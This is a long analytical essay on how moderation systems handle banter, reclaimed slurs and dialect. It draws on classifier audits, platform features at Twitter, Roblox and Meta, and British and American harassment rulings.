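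Sap and colleagues ran their classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, including 374 Black and 3,184 white users. The classifier trained on the smaller set gave Black users' tweets an average probability of 20.0 percent of being offensive, compared with 13.5 percent for white users' tweets, a ratio of about 1.5. When the researchers sorted tweets by guessed dialect instead, the averages were 38.7 and 18.5 percent, a ratio of about 2.1. Because a gap remains when race is self-reported, errors in guessing dialect can't explain the whole gap. They may not explain the difference between the two ratios either, because many Black users don't tweet in African American English, and a classifier that penalises the dialect would affect them less.

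The classifiers in both studies are long out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The labeling errors still matter because any model that learns from people who misread a dialect can learn the same mistake. Davidson and colleagues also asked what a platform should do when a white user directs the "-a" form at a Black user, and how the relationship between them should affect the decision. They left the question open and could not have answered it with their data.

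### Drag queens and white nationalists

In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran Perspective on the Twitter accounts of drag queens and white nationalists. Many of the drag queens' accounts received higher toxicity scores than the white nationalists' accounts. To explain this, the researchers draw on linguistic studies of "mock impoliteness", a kind of banter that LGBTQ people use to cope with hostility. A drag queen trading insults with her friends can score higher than a white nationalist who calmly argues that some races are inferior, because her insults contain words that raise the score.

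The comparison combines both kinds of error, but it is easy to read too much into it. Perspective measures rudeness, not hatred, so a high score for a filthy joke isn't strictly wrong by Jigsaw's definition. The error occurs when a platform removes the joke because of its score. An average for a whole account also doesn't show which tweets were banter and which were real quarrels, and drag queens, who often insult people as part of the act, don't represent LGBTQ users in general. Still, the results of Dorn and colleagues' tests of reclaimed slurs are consistent with the comparison.

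### Five commercial services

Platforms can rent moderation models instead of building their own. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five such services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. They used four existing datasets, each balanced between hateful and harmless examples. The table gives the results for two of them. One consists of short posts with explicit hate, and the other focuses on implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes or insinuation instead of slurs.

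| Service | Explicit set: harmless flagged (%) | Explicit set: hateful missed (%) | Implicit set: harmless flagged (%) | Implicit set: hateful missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44.2 | 20.0 | 12.9 | 25.1 |
| Google Text Moderation | 76.8 | 4.0 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61.2 | 10.3 | 32.0 | 42.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 53.4 |
| Perspective API | 42.3 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 55.0 |

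Every service wrongly flagged at least 40% of the harmless posts in the explicit set, where harmless posts often contain the same words as hateful ones. With implicit hate, the services flagged fewer harmless posts but usually missed far more of the hateful ones. The same group can easily suffer from both problems, because the services respond to words that name the group and miss hostility that doesn't use those words.

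Hartmann and colleagues tested the effect of naming a group by taking neutral sentences and replacing a word for a marginalised group with one for the majority. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, but the broader LGBTQ+ label added only 0.05. Words for Latino people often scored slightly lower than words for white people, so the services weren't biased against every minority. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall.

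On a partly machine-written dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 posts about Jewish people. Only half of the 400 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. It also flagged many harmless posts about disabled people, while most of the services missed an unusually large share of the hatred aimed at them. A disabled person could therefore have a post about her own life removed while an insinuating remark about disabled people stayed up.

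The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to the services' mistakes. Words such as "gay" and "jews" made the services more likely to label harmless posts as hateful, while positive words such as "lucky" and "health" made them more likely to miss hateful posts.

Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 928 wrongful flags by apparent cause. Dialect accounted for between 1 and 7 percent of them, depending on the service, and reclaimed language for up to 10 percent. Posts that only mentioned or described a group usually made up a larger share. The datasets were not a representative sample of posts by dialect speakers, so the low percentages don't show that dialect is a minor problem for them. Sorting the flags also took some judgement, and agreement between the two coders had a kappa of 0.61.

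The 2019 studies by Sap, Davidson and their colleagues grouped tweets by who probably wrote them, while the audit by Hartmann and colleagues grouped posts by whom they were about. If gay people use the word "gay" most, a service that over-flags it will mostly affect them, but the audit doesn't measure that. The services have also changed since the audit. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, for example, dates from September 2024, just after the audit ended.

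### One day on Twitter in eight languages

Hateful posts are rarer on real platforms than in balanced test sets. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses random samples of everything posted on Twitter on 21 September 2022. The samples contain 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful.

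The researchers tested Perspective, publicly available hate speech classifiers and two small general-purpose language models. They measured average precision, which summarises a model's precision as its threshold falls and it catches more of the hateful tweets. A perfect model scores 100 percent, while one that ranks tweets at random scores about the share of tweets that are hateful, which was under 1 percent in most samples.

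| Sample | Best model's average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| French | 37.7 |
| Spanish | 34.1 |
| German | 19.3 |
| Portuguese | 14.5 |
| Indonesian | 11.1 |
| Arabic | 10.2 |
| English | 10.1 |
| Turkish | 6.5 |
| India | 42.9 |
| Nigeria | 30.9 |
| United States | 12.3 |
| Kenya | 9.1 |

Tonneau and colleagues report averages of 23.1 percent for the European languages and 9.3 percent for the others. These figures are accurate but a little misleading, because French and Spanish raise the European average. English, by far the most studied language, did no better than Arabic or Indonesian.

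One reason may be that high average precision is harder to achieve when hatred is rarer, and the English and US samples contained less of it than the Indian one. The Kenyan result is based on only 31 hateful tweets. A low score in this table therefore can't prove that a model understands one language worse than another, though it does mean that a platform in that setting would have trouble using the model.

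False positives and missed hateful tweets both contributed. None of the best models reached 50 percent precision and 50 percent recall at the same threshold in any sample. Among the 50 tweets that the best model scored as most hateful in each sample, about a third on average were offensive but not hateful, meaning that they contained swearing or insults unrelated to the target's group. Insults between friends would mostly fall into this class. The offensive class was larger than the hateful class in every sample, from 2.5 times as large in French to 19 times in Portuguese, so the same tendency to confuse the two would produce more wrongful flags in some languages than in others. The hateful tweets that the models missed were disproportionately about politics and gender.

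The samples have no information about who knew whom, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The two language models had only 8 billion parameters, so their poor results are weak evidence about today's best models.

### What users report

All these audits test models outside the platforms that use them. Users, unlike auditors, know what happened to their own posts. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey of 909 social media users and a closer reading of 207 responses. The researchers asked which groups had lost posts or accounts for reasons they disagreed with. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals than other groups.

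The removed content differed greatly between groups. Conservatives described losing posts that platforms considered offensive, hateful or false, including claims about Covid. Transgender users often lost posts as "adult" content that they said followed the rules. They also lost posts about being trans or queer and posts that criticised a dominant group, such as men. Black users often lost posts about racism or racial justice.

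Haimson and colleagues conclude that the conservatives' removals often followed the rules, while many of the others were mistakes or fell in a grey area. As with flagging rates and error rates in the 2019 studies, a group can lose more posts because moderators misjudge it or because it breaks the rules more often. The conclusion is plausible, and the researchers cite several studies that found no unfair treatment of conservative posts. But they relied on people's descriptions of posts, most of which could no longer be checked. They also say that they centre the concerns of oppressed people, which may have affected how they read the unclear cases. Because the survey asked about removals that people disagreed with, a group that is quicker to dispute decisions would report more of them.

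A field study that used real posts from a neighbourhood platform, rather than people's memories, found that five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. Human users did the same. Someone who quotes the insult a neighbour shouted at her repeats the offensive words, so a tool that reacts to words may classify her post as abuse. The users' flagging suggests that replacing the algorithm wouldn't solve the whole problem, because platforms also act on user reports.

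Self-reports cover every step of that process, including user complaints, moderators' decisions and failed appeals. They can also reveal consequences that no test of a model would detect, such as a trans user losing contact with the people who supported her. In *(In)visible moderation*, a study of marginalised users on Twitch and Reddit, Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) point out that the processes behind removals are largely invisible, which makes bias hard to assess. An outsider can't learn from an audit of Perspective which threshold a platform uses or whether a person reviews the flags.

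Surveys can't easily establish how often moderation goes wrong. Respondents remember some removals and forget others, may never notice that a platform has hidden a post, and have an interest in thinking they did nothing wrong. A survey of removals also doesn't count the abuse that stayed up. An auditor can submit the same sentence twice with one word changed, and can measure both wrongful flags and missed abuse on the same posts. Surveys and audits both show that Black and LGBTQ users face more wrongful flags than most, which is more convincing than either result alone. Neither method has measured how many of those flags were for banter between friends.

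### Telling annotators more

If crowd workers mislabel tweets because they don't recognise the dialect, telling them the dialect might help. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets, collecting five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One group of workers saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect, with instructions to treat that as a clue to the author's race. A third group was encouraged to consider the author's likely race directly. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

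| Extra information | Could offend someone (%) | Offends the worker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 26.9 |
| Dialect | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| Likely race | 30.1 | 18.0 |

Every reduction was statistically significant except the effect of dialect information on workers' own offence. The change is substantial for such a simple measure, but it may not all have been an improvement. Nobody knew the right answer for each tweet, so workers may have excused some real abuse along with the friendly talk. Three-quarters of participants were white, and some may have become more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced.

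Another common proposal is to recruit more varied annotators, but the best evidence suggests that variety by itself matters less than people might expect. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed one dataset in which 262 people rated Reddit comments for offensiveness and another in which 1,385 people rated social media comments for hate speech. In neither dataset did an annotator's age, gender, ethnicity or any other recorded trait predict the ratings on its own. The wording of the comments mattered more, and some traits mattered only in combination with it. For example, older annotators' ratings of the Reddit comments depended more on whether a comment contained hateful words.

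The statistical method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed modest differences between groups. Maurer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other people did, and African American English as more toxic. A model trained on those annotators' labels would flag too many of Black users' posts and miss too many anti-Black statements. Varied annotators may therefore help most with particular kinds of post, and a platform that averages everyone's ratings could lose that benefit.

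Expertise doesn't guarantee fair labels. Feminist and anti-racist activists annotated one of the datasets that Davidson and colleagues used, but the classifier trained on it still labelled Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3 versus 1.2 percent). In *IYKYK*, annotators judging slurs aimed at their own communities often disagreed with each other.

### Stricter definitions, new training data and human review

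*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) tested how much written criteria improve agreement. Two students labelled 400 tweets as toxic or not using their own judgement, and two others labelled the same tweets using detailed rules. Agreement (kappa) was 0.52 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second. Some of the difference may come from the students themselves, because both students in the second pair had studied linguistics and received training, while one in the first pair studied marketing.

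Hou's rules count a tweet as toxic only if it is both aggressive and aimed at someone else, which protects a good deal of casual speech. A woman's tweet that she is obsessed with her boyfriend isn't toxic under these rules, even though it contains two words that many classifiers treat as slurs, because she isn't attacking anyone. The rules protect banter much less. A sister's "You are so dumb" is aimed at someone and contains an insult, so annotators who followed the rules would probably call it toxic.

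Hou also reports that language models used such rules to label data, and that small models trained on these labels outperformed models trained on a much larger set of human labels. Better overall performance does not necessarily mean a smaller gap between dialects, as the accuracy figures from Sap and colleagues illustrate.

More training data may not help much if it covers the wrong targets of hatred. Tonneau and colleagues found that models did better where existing datasets covered the same targets as real tweets (a correlation of 0.76), while the number of labelled examples had no significant link to performance. A correlation across 12 samples doesn't establish causation, but it suggests that a platform in Turkey or Kenya should find out who gets attacked there before collecting more data.

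Some errors can be reduced by changing the threshold instead of the model. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective missed 75.4 percent of hateful posts in the partly machine-written dataset and wrongly flagged only 1.2 percent of harmless ones. Yet it scored a random hateful post above a random harmless one about 83 percent of the time, so a lower threshold would catch many more hateful posts. In the invented example, though, a lower threshold on a platform used by both communities would also flag more friendly posts, most of them from B.

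A platform could instead have people check whatever the model flags, but the workload and the benefit differ by language. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that if moderators reviewed the 10 percent of tweets that the best public model scored highest, they would find 70 to 90 percent of all hateful tweets in most samples, but only about 40 percent in Turkish. For English, they would have had to read 5.1 million tweets in a single day, which would have left little time to find out whether the people in a tweet were friends.

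## Platform rules and features that use relationship signals

Many platform rules on abuse depend partly on what the speaker meant, but the data used to train moderation models rarely records it. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) reviews papers that describe 42 datasets of online abuse. Twenty datasets mentioned intent in the annotators' instructions or definitions, 15 gave annotators context such as the surrounding conversation, and 14 asked them to identify the target. Only three did all of these. The count of 20 may overstate how many datasets record intent, because a definition can mention intent without anyone recording it for each post.

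Models trained on such data classify messages mostly by their wording. One of them, ToxicBERT, flags "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat, although most people would guess that it is a complaint between people who live together.

Some platform rules can be broken without bad intent. Wang and colleagues quote a TikTok rule from May 2024 against content that "intends to or does attack" a group, which a well-meaning post could break. Discord, a chat platform, relies more on intent. Its *How do you define troll-y?* defines bullying as unwanted behaviour intended to distress or intimidate particular people. It is hard to judge whether behaviour is unwanted, or what it was intended to do, without knowing the people involved.

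A platform that can't see the relationship between two users can look at how often they interact, let them declare that they know each other, wait for the target to complain, or let a community decide what counts as harm.

### Written exceptions for slurs

For several years, Meta's hate speech rules have allowed people to use slurs for themselves or in an empowering way if their intent is clear. Meta's Oversight Board has had to apply this exception in disputed cases. Instagram, which Meta owns, set a similar condition for people who share hate speech to challenge it. Its May 2024 rules, quoted by Wang and colleagues, read, "we ask that you express your intent clearly".

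The exception for slurs suits pride reclamation better than insular reclamation. A man who posts that he is proud to be queer is talking about himself and finds the word empowering. A gay man who greets another with a slur is not talking about himself, and his greeting expresses camaraderie more than empowerment. A sympathetic moderator could interpret the exception broadly enough to cover the greeting, but the speaker would still have to make his intent clear, which friends rarely do when they greet each other.

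Better-written rules would solve only part of the problem. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg has an AI model apply nine platforms' written hate speech rules to test statements, using 29 versions of the rules since 2022. The model makes mistakes when the rules are short and broad. For example, it reads Snapchat's ban on content that demeans people for their immigration status as banning criticism of immigration policy too. A more detailed rule could prevent that mistake. But the model is given only the rule and the statement, so it would have to guess how to apply any exception that depends on who is speaking.

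### Twitter's prompts

In 2020 Twitter, now called X, began testing a prompt that appeared before a user posted a reply that its software had flagged as offensive. The user could edit the reply, delete it or send it anyway. Twitter acknowledged that the early prompts often failed to distinguish offensive language from sarcasm and friendly banter.

In May 2021 Twitter released a version of the system that considered the relationship between the two accounts. The company reasoned that if two accounts follow and reply to each other often, their owners probably better understand the tone each prefers (quoted in NY1, 2021). Twitter also adjusted the system to allow for reclaimed language.

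Contact records are only a rough guide to how close two people are, but they are good enough for deciding when to show a prompt. A sister who is wrongly prompted while teasing her brother loses a second or two, and a hostile stranger who wrongly gets no prompt posts what he could have posted despite one. Mistakes do much more harm when a platform uses the same evidence to decide whether to remove a post or suspend an account.

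*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) provides the best measurement of the prompts. It reports a six-week experiment that randomly assigned half of 219,052 Twitter users to receive prompts, at most twice a day.

| Outcome | Without prompts | With prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies per user | 6.20 | 5.80 | −6.4% |
| All replies per user | 198.79 | 201.47 | +1.3% (not significant) |
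| Offensive share of the replies that flagged tweets received | 3.1% | 2.9% | −5.8% |

The prompts reduced offensive replies without making people reply less overall. Users sent 69 percent of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9 percent and edited 22 percent. In a sample of 100 edited replies, 37 became less offensive, 3 became more offensive and 60 stayed about the same, often because the user changed nothing important or put asterisks in a swear word. So about 17 percent of prompts led to a cancelled or milder reply. Users became more likely to send their replies unchanged as they saw more prompts.

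NY1 reported larger effects from Twitter's earlier tests, in which 34 percent of prompted people revised or withheld their reply, and people wrote 11 percent fewer offensive replies after a single prompt. The later experiment is more informative because it had a randomised control group and a published method.

Neither set of figures shows that considering the relationship helped. The experiment ended on 8 April 2021, about a month before Twitter announced the new version. The main conditions for a prompt were that the tweet was in English, replied to someone else and scored above a threshold for offensive text. Katsaros and colleagues mention no relationship signal.

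The experiment also didn't separate abuse from banter. Before it began, five annotators rated each of 1,929 replies that met the conditions for a prompt, and the majority called 95 percent of them toxic. The annotators saw the tweet being answered but didn't know the people involved. Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge that other people might find some of those replies inoffensive. The same text classifier then counted offensive replies during the experiment, so cancelling a harmless insult to a friend looked like a success.

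A better test would randomly assign users to prompts with or without the relationship signal, then ask recipients whether the flagged replies bothered them. Twitter could then have learned whether the signal reduced prompts for banter without also reducing them for abuse.

### Roblox's trusted friends

Roblox, a gaming platform with many underage users, lets people declare a relationship instead of inferring one itself. Its *Revolutionizing Digital Connection* (2025) introduced "trusted connections" for users aged 13 and over. Users first verify their age, usually with a video selfie that software uses to estimate it. They can then add someone they know by scanning a QR code or importing their phone contacts.

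Trusted connections on Roblox could use voice chat and unfiltered text chat in private groups called parties. Roblox said on its developer forum that its filter wouldn't automatically block parts of their messages. A spokesperson gave "butt-head" as an example of a word that would get through, according to a Verge report reproduced in TechYes' *Roblox trusted connections age estimation privacy*. Roblox argued that freer chat would give teenagers less reason to move their conversations to other apps, where they might face greater risks.

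In April 2026 Roblox renamed the feature "trusted friends". *Friends are Back* (2026) announced that children under 13 would soon be able to add trusted friends with a parent's approval, and that linked parents would become trusted friends automatically.

According to Roblox's help page, both people must agree to the connection and either can end it. The connection is therefore better evidence of what the pair currently accept than a record of past contact, which can outlast a friendship. If two friends fall out, either can remove the other and the filter returns.

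Still, agreeing to unfiltered chat doesn't mean accepting every insult. A boy may trust his sister and still not want jokes about his stammer. A QR scan is also poor evidence of goodwill, since a classmate who bullies him can stand next to him and hold up a phone. The boy can remove or report the classmate, but he may be afraid of what will happen at school if he does.

Roblox's descriptions don't make clear how much the feature permits. According to the help page, trusted friends can chat without filters, depending on their age and region. The April announcement says that the usual safety settings apply to all chat, including between trusted friends, and that users may not use profanity. These statements may be compatible if the announcement mainly concerns younger children, or chat inside games, where the help page confirms that the filters stay on. But teenagers who read both would have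 trouble telling which insults they can use.

Roblox has begun to rewrite profanity in ordinary game chat instead of replacing it with # signs (Roblox, *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility*, 2026). Rewriting keeps the conversation readable, but it can ruin a joke that depends on the original word.

### What gets past Roblox's filter

In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) tested how well the ordinary filter works. They recorded public servers of four popular games in 2024 and 2025 and used software to read about 2 million messages from the video. Roblox had masked part of the text in about 4 percent of them.

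The researchers grouped the messages into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each. A language model marked 7,254 of these, or about 19 percent, as potentially unsafe. People then reviewed marked messages until they stopped finding new kinds of problem. They found many messages involving grooming, bullying, threats or the sharing of personal information. The model raised some false alarms and probably missed some harmful messages, so the 19 percent is not the share of conversations in which the filter failed.

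The researchers also studied 94 users whose messages Roblox had filtered. These users got around the filter by splitting phrases over several lines, using code words, changing spellings and testing which words would get through.

The evaluation measured only missed abuse, so it doesn't show how often Roblox blocks friendly chat. The reviewers didn't know which players were friends, so they may have counted some banter as bullying. Because the recordings came from public games, they don't show what happens in trusted friends' unfiltered parties.

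The results suggest that a word filter offers limited protection against grooming, which can develop gradually without forbidden words. Letting friends call each other "butt-head" therefore probably does little to weaken protection against groomers. It weakens protection against bullies more, because they often use insults. Roblox still monitors unfiltered conversations for what it calls critical harm, giving grooming as its example, but a friend's cruel joke might not qualify.

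A declared relationship is also only as reliable as the checks on who can declare one. In August 2026, Australia's online safety regulator found that adult strangers could still send connection requests to children on Roblox (Ars Technica, *Roblox must make changes after failing to block adults creeping on kids*, 2026). The company promised improvements (Moon, *Roblox vows to make changes*, 2026). An ordinary connection request doesn't unlock unfiltered chat, and Roblox requires a QR scan or phone contact before a teenager and an adult can become trusted friends. The finding is a reason to test that requirement independently, though it doesn't show that strangers got around it.

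### Waiting for the target to report

Meta's bullying rules have long treated some milder attacks on private adults as violations only if the target reports them, because only the target can tell whether a mock insult bothered them. Friends can keep insulting each other if neither reports the other, and a moderator doesn't have to work out that they are friends.

Suppose that people who know each other exchange 1,000 insults, of which 900 are welcome and 100 hurt the target. If the targets report 30 of the hurtful insults and 5 of the welcome ones, about 86 percent of reports are correct, which is more accurate than any platform could expect to be from the words alone. But 70 hurtful insults go unreported. People who are afraid of a partner are less likely to report than people who are merely annoyed with a colleague, so a rule that relies on targets' reports may fail most often where the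 harm is worst.

Even a target who isn't frightened may keep quiet to avoid looking thin-skinned, so silence is much weaker evidence than a report.

Some targets can't report an insult because they never see it. Classmates may mock a boy in a group chat he isn't in, or someone may block a former friend before posting about her. The dead can't report either, although Discord forbids what it calls grief trolling, which includes jokes about a dead person. Even if one person accepts a slur, it may still harm others in the group.

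A rule that accepts reports only from the target also prevents other people from helping. One person interviewed for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* described how communities organise local networks to report an abusive account together until the platform acts. The same tactic can silence someone who has done nothing wrong, and Wang and colleagues warn that coordinated reports can mislead moderators.

Discord describes teenagers who, as a joke, falsely reported their friends for being underage. Discord doesn't limit bullying reports to the target, but it reduces the harm of mistakes, such as penalizing someone whose supposed victim was in on the joke. It starts with warnings for less serious violations and is testing temporary suspensions in place of permanent bans.

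A reasonable compromise is to let anyone report a message, and to respond to a report of a mild insult by privately asking the target whether they minded. The platform could act without the target's answer when a message contains a threat or the target has already told the sender to stop. It would have to hide the question from the sender, which is difficult if the sender is an abusive partner who reads the target's phone.

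### Letting a community decide

Blacksky is a social media community for Black users, built on the same open technology as the social network Bluesky. *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety* (Lauwerends, 2026) describes how Blacksky's members vote on new moderation labels through a tool called the People's Assembly. The labels cover anti-Black harassment, hostility towards Black women and "digital blackface", which includes non-Black people using images of Black people to express their own feelings.

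Whether a post counts as digital blackface depends on who posts it. A reaction GIF of a Black celebrity might be called digital blackface if a white user shares it, but not if a Black user does. Most general rules ignore this distinction. A community that knows its regular members may be able to apply it fairly well, but with strangers, someone has to judge the poster's race from a profile.

Community decisions make the most sense when members understand a norm that outsiders miss. But members can also disagree, as the annotators in *IYKYK* often did about slurs aimed at their own communities. A vote can settle which rule to apply, but it may not change whether the losing side finds a post harmful. Another interviewee in that study worried that user-guided systems can amplify a false claim if enough people agree with it.

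Labels make such disagreements easier to tolerate than removals do, because a platform can leave a labelled post up and let readers choose whether to hide it. Personal filters go further by letting each user set their own rules. *IYKYK* notes that a Black user who turned on a proposed N-word filter to avoid racists would also lose friendly posts from other Black people. Personal filters also leave users to protect themselves. The researchers suggest that platforms might instead use smaller models that reflect particular communities' norms.

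### Meta replaces human reviewers with AI

During 2026 Meta cut its human moderation staff and relied more on AI. It reports that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers when enforcing its rules, and found 10 percent more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises complaints that Meta employees made to the *Guardian*. The employees said that the AI misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly removes posts. They also said that some teams have as little as half their former staff, and that users find it harder than before to get mistakes corrected.

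Both accounts could be true, because 13 percent is an average over many kinds of content. Suppose human reviewers made 100 mistakes, 20 of them on banter, and the AI makes 87, 35 of them on banter. The AI would make fewer mistakes overall but 75 percent more on banter. Meta's figure doesn't show whether something like this has happened. The employees' complaints don't show how often it happens, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs have reasons to notice the AI's failures.

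The complaint about corrections matters especially for relationship-dependent acts. Human reviewers usually don't know the relationship either, so replacing them with AI may lose little information when the first decision is made. But on appeal, the people involved can explain that they are siblings, or the target can confirm that she knew it was a joke. An AI could also consider this evidence, but only if Meta collects it and gives users a workable way to appeal.

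### The privacy objection

A platform that excuses insults between friends needs to know who is friends with whom. If it also excuses reclaimed slurs, it may want to know who is Black or gay, which is much more dangerous information. *IYKYK* rejects predicting authors' identities to improve hate speech detection, on the grounds that it "supports surveillance infrastructure".

A system that guesses which users are gay so that it can leave their posts up also creates a list of people classified as gay. The platform could use the list for advertising, hackers could steal it, and a government that punishes homosexuality could demand it. Most of the risk would fall on the users the system was supposed to help, though a wrong guess could also endanger a straight user.

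Defenders of relationship signals can reply that ignoring relationships also does harm, since Black and LGBTQ users are already wrongly flagged more often than most. This is a good reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't justify guessing people's sexuality, particularly when attempts to use author profiles have barely improved detection.

Many useful signals don't require a platform to guess anyone's race or sexuality. It can check whether two people reply to each other, whether both have agreed to looser rules, or whether the target has complained. These signals help more with banter than with slurs, because group membership matters more for slurs. When a platform can't tell whether someone using a slur belongs to the group it refers to, it could use milder measures, such as prompts or labels.

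The approaches also differ in what data they collect and in whether they work in end-to-end encrypted chats, where the platform can't read the messages.

| Approach | Information the platform needs | Use in encrypted chats |
|---|---|---|
| Contact patterns | Who follows and replies to whom | Possible only if the service keeps contact records |
| Declared friendship | The declaration and, at Roblox, an age check | Possible, because the declaration is separate from the messages |
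| Target reports | The reported message | Possible if the recipient can pass the message on |
| Community labels | The post, and sometimes the poster's identity | Possible only for messages that someone shares |

Users give up some privacy even when they declare relationships voluntarily. Roblox says it deletes selfies after using them to estimate a user's age, but eligible friends may then see the user's age group. Teenagers can also let a parent see their list of trusted friends, and some may feel they have little choice. Roblox still monitors unfiltered chat, so it isn't private.

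Another way to reach encrypted chats is to check a message before it leaves the sender's phone. Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, explored this idea in design workshops with 18 people: researchers, experts on online abuse, moderators of large communities on Reddit, Discord and Twitch, and people who had regretted sending toxic messages. The groups imagined a phone keyboard that warns users about toxic text in any app.

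The workshops identified several things such a keyboard would need to take into account, including the relationship between the sender and the recipient, histories of oppression, and differences in power. They also found that someone could misuse the keyboard by rewording a message until the warning disappeared, or by treating a high toxicity score as a prize.

A keyboard that judged messages entirely on the phone wouldn't need to send them to a company. The phone may already hold years of conversation between the two people, so the keyboard could learn, for example, that a sister and brother insult each other daily. But the owner would have to trust software that reads everything they type, and a later update could make it report what it finds. The safest version would only warn the sender, store no judgements about anyone's identity, and let the owner turn it off.

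## Decisions by courts, an appeals board and schools

Courts and tribunals can collect much of the evidence a platform lacks. They can read old messages, question both people, and ask colleagues how the two usually treated each other. But they often still have to infer from someone's conduct whether an insult hurt.

### Teasing and roughhousing on an oil platform

The best-known American ruling on the subject is *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1998. Joseph Oncale worked with an all-male crew on an oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico. He said two men with authority over him had sexually assaulted him and one of them had threatened to rape him. He complained, got no help from the company and resigned. The lower courts dismissed his claim because he and the men he accused were the same sex.

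The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that harassment between men can be illegal sex discrimination if it happens because of the victim's sex and is bad enough to change his working conditions. To keep ordinary roughhousing out of the courts, judges and juries have to consider the social context and ask how a reasonable person in the victim's position would experience the conduct. Justice Scalia gave the example of a football coach who smacks a player on the buttocks. That is not harassment, but it might be if the coach did the same to his secretary.

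This test uses more information than the relationship labels in the study by Jurgens and colleagues, whose annotators imagined an average listener. A jury can imagine someone with Oncale's history, miles from shore with the men he has accused. But the opinion gave little guidance on when horseplay becomes illegal, as the Los Angeles Times' *Same-Sex Harassment Illegal, Says High Court* noted at the time. Scalia's example contrasts two easy cases, so it doesn't help much with a player who hates being smacked and has never said so. The Court also didn't decide whether Oncale had been harassed, and the parties later settled, so no jury applied the test to his case.

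### "Banter" in British tribunals

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 defines harassment as unwanted conduct, related to a characteristic such as race, disability or sex, that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating a hostile or degrading environment for them. The Act has no "banter" defence. An employer who calls the conduct banter is usually arguing that it wasn't unwanted or didn't have that effect.

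That argument succeeded at the Employment Appeal Tribunal in *Mr D P Evans v Xactly Corporation Limited* (2018). David Evans, a sales representative with close links to the Traveller community, lost his job after eleven and a half months in which he had sold nothing. He complained, among other things, that a colleague had once called him a "fat ginger pikey". "Pikey" is a slur for Travellers.

The first tribunal accepted that the remark was derogatory on its face, then looked at how the two men and their office normally behaved. Evans and the colleague who made the remark were friends who socialised outside work before and after it. Evans regularly called another friend "fat paddy". A senior director who sat nearby disliked the team's way of talking but had never seen Evans upset by it, and called it "an extension of the friendship". Evans's manager had taken other people aside when they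 went too far. The tribunal concluded that the remark was not unwanted, that the colleague hadn't meant to degrade Evans, that Evans wasn't offended, and that it would have been unreasonable in the circumstances for him to feel degraded.

Some teasing in the same office was not acceptable. Evans used to hug a colleague called Sarah and call her "pudding". She told her manager that she had asked Evans to stop and that he hadn't, and the managers told Evans his behaviour was inappropriate. Someone who knew only that banter was common in the office would have missed the difference between her case and his.

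Some of the evidence against Evans is weaker than it looks. His own insults show that he accepted rough talk in general, but not necessarily this slur. The tribunal relied on his silence at the time, but it also thought he might have mentioned the remark to his manager outside a pub that June. Still, the tribunal had reason to doubt him, because he made a formal complaint only when he was facing dismissal and then asked for around £78,000 to leave.

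The ruling also doesn't address the remark's effect on other Travellers, because the Act's test concerned its effect on Evans. If a Traveller at the next desk had overheard the remark and brought a claim, Evans's friendship with the speaker would have been a much weaker defence. *Evans v Xactly Corporation Limited*, a note on the case by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, stresses that the same words may well be harassment in other circumstances.

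The Employment Appeal Tribunal's December 2025 ruling in *Emma Nunn v G and MJ Crouch and Son Ltd* involved a bigger difference in power. Nunn was the accounts manager at a family vehicle-recovery firm and a long-standing friend of the family. Adam Crouch, who ran the firm, sent her sexually explicit WhatsApp messages about another employee. One colleague called her "eye candy", and she learned that another had been calling her "the office cougar". The first tribunal found Crouch's messages vulgar and grossly inappropriate for work, but it rejected Nunn's claims of sexual harassment because it concluded that she hadn't minded at the time.

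The tribunal relied on her friendship with Crouch, on evidence that she had laughed at some of the remarks, and on her failure to complain about them at the time. She had told Crouch that what he did was wrong, but it took this as advice to a friend about his behaviour towards the other woman. She had also complained promptly about other things, including messages from his brother, which suggested that she could object when something upset her.

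Her lawyer argued on appeal that when a woman plays along with offensive remarks, a tribunal must always consider whether she is doing it to fit in. Research on teasing supports this concern, since targets are under pressure to take a joke well. The appeal judge replied that the first tribunal had considered this possibility and rejected it on the evidence. He also quoted an earlier ruling that tribunals should be wary of giving too much weight to a delay in complaining, because victims can find it very hard to object immediately.

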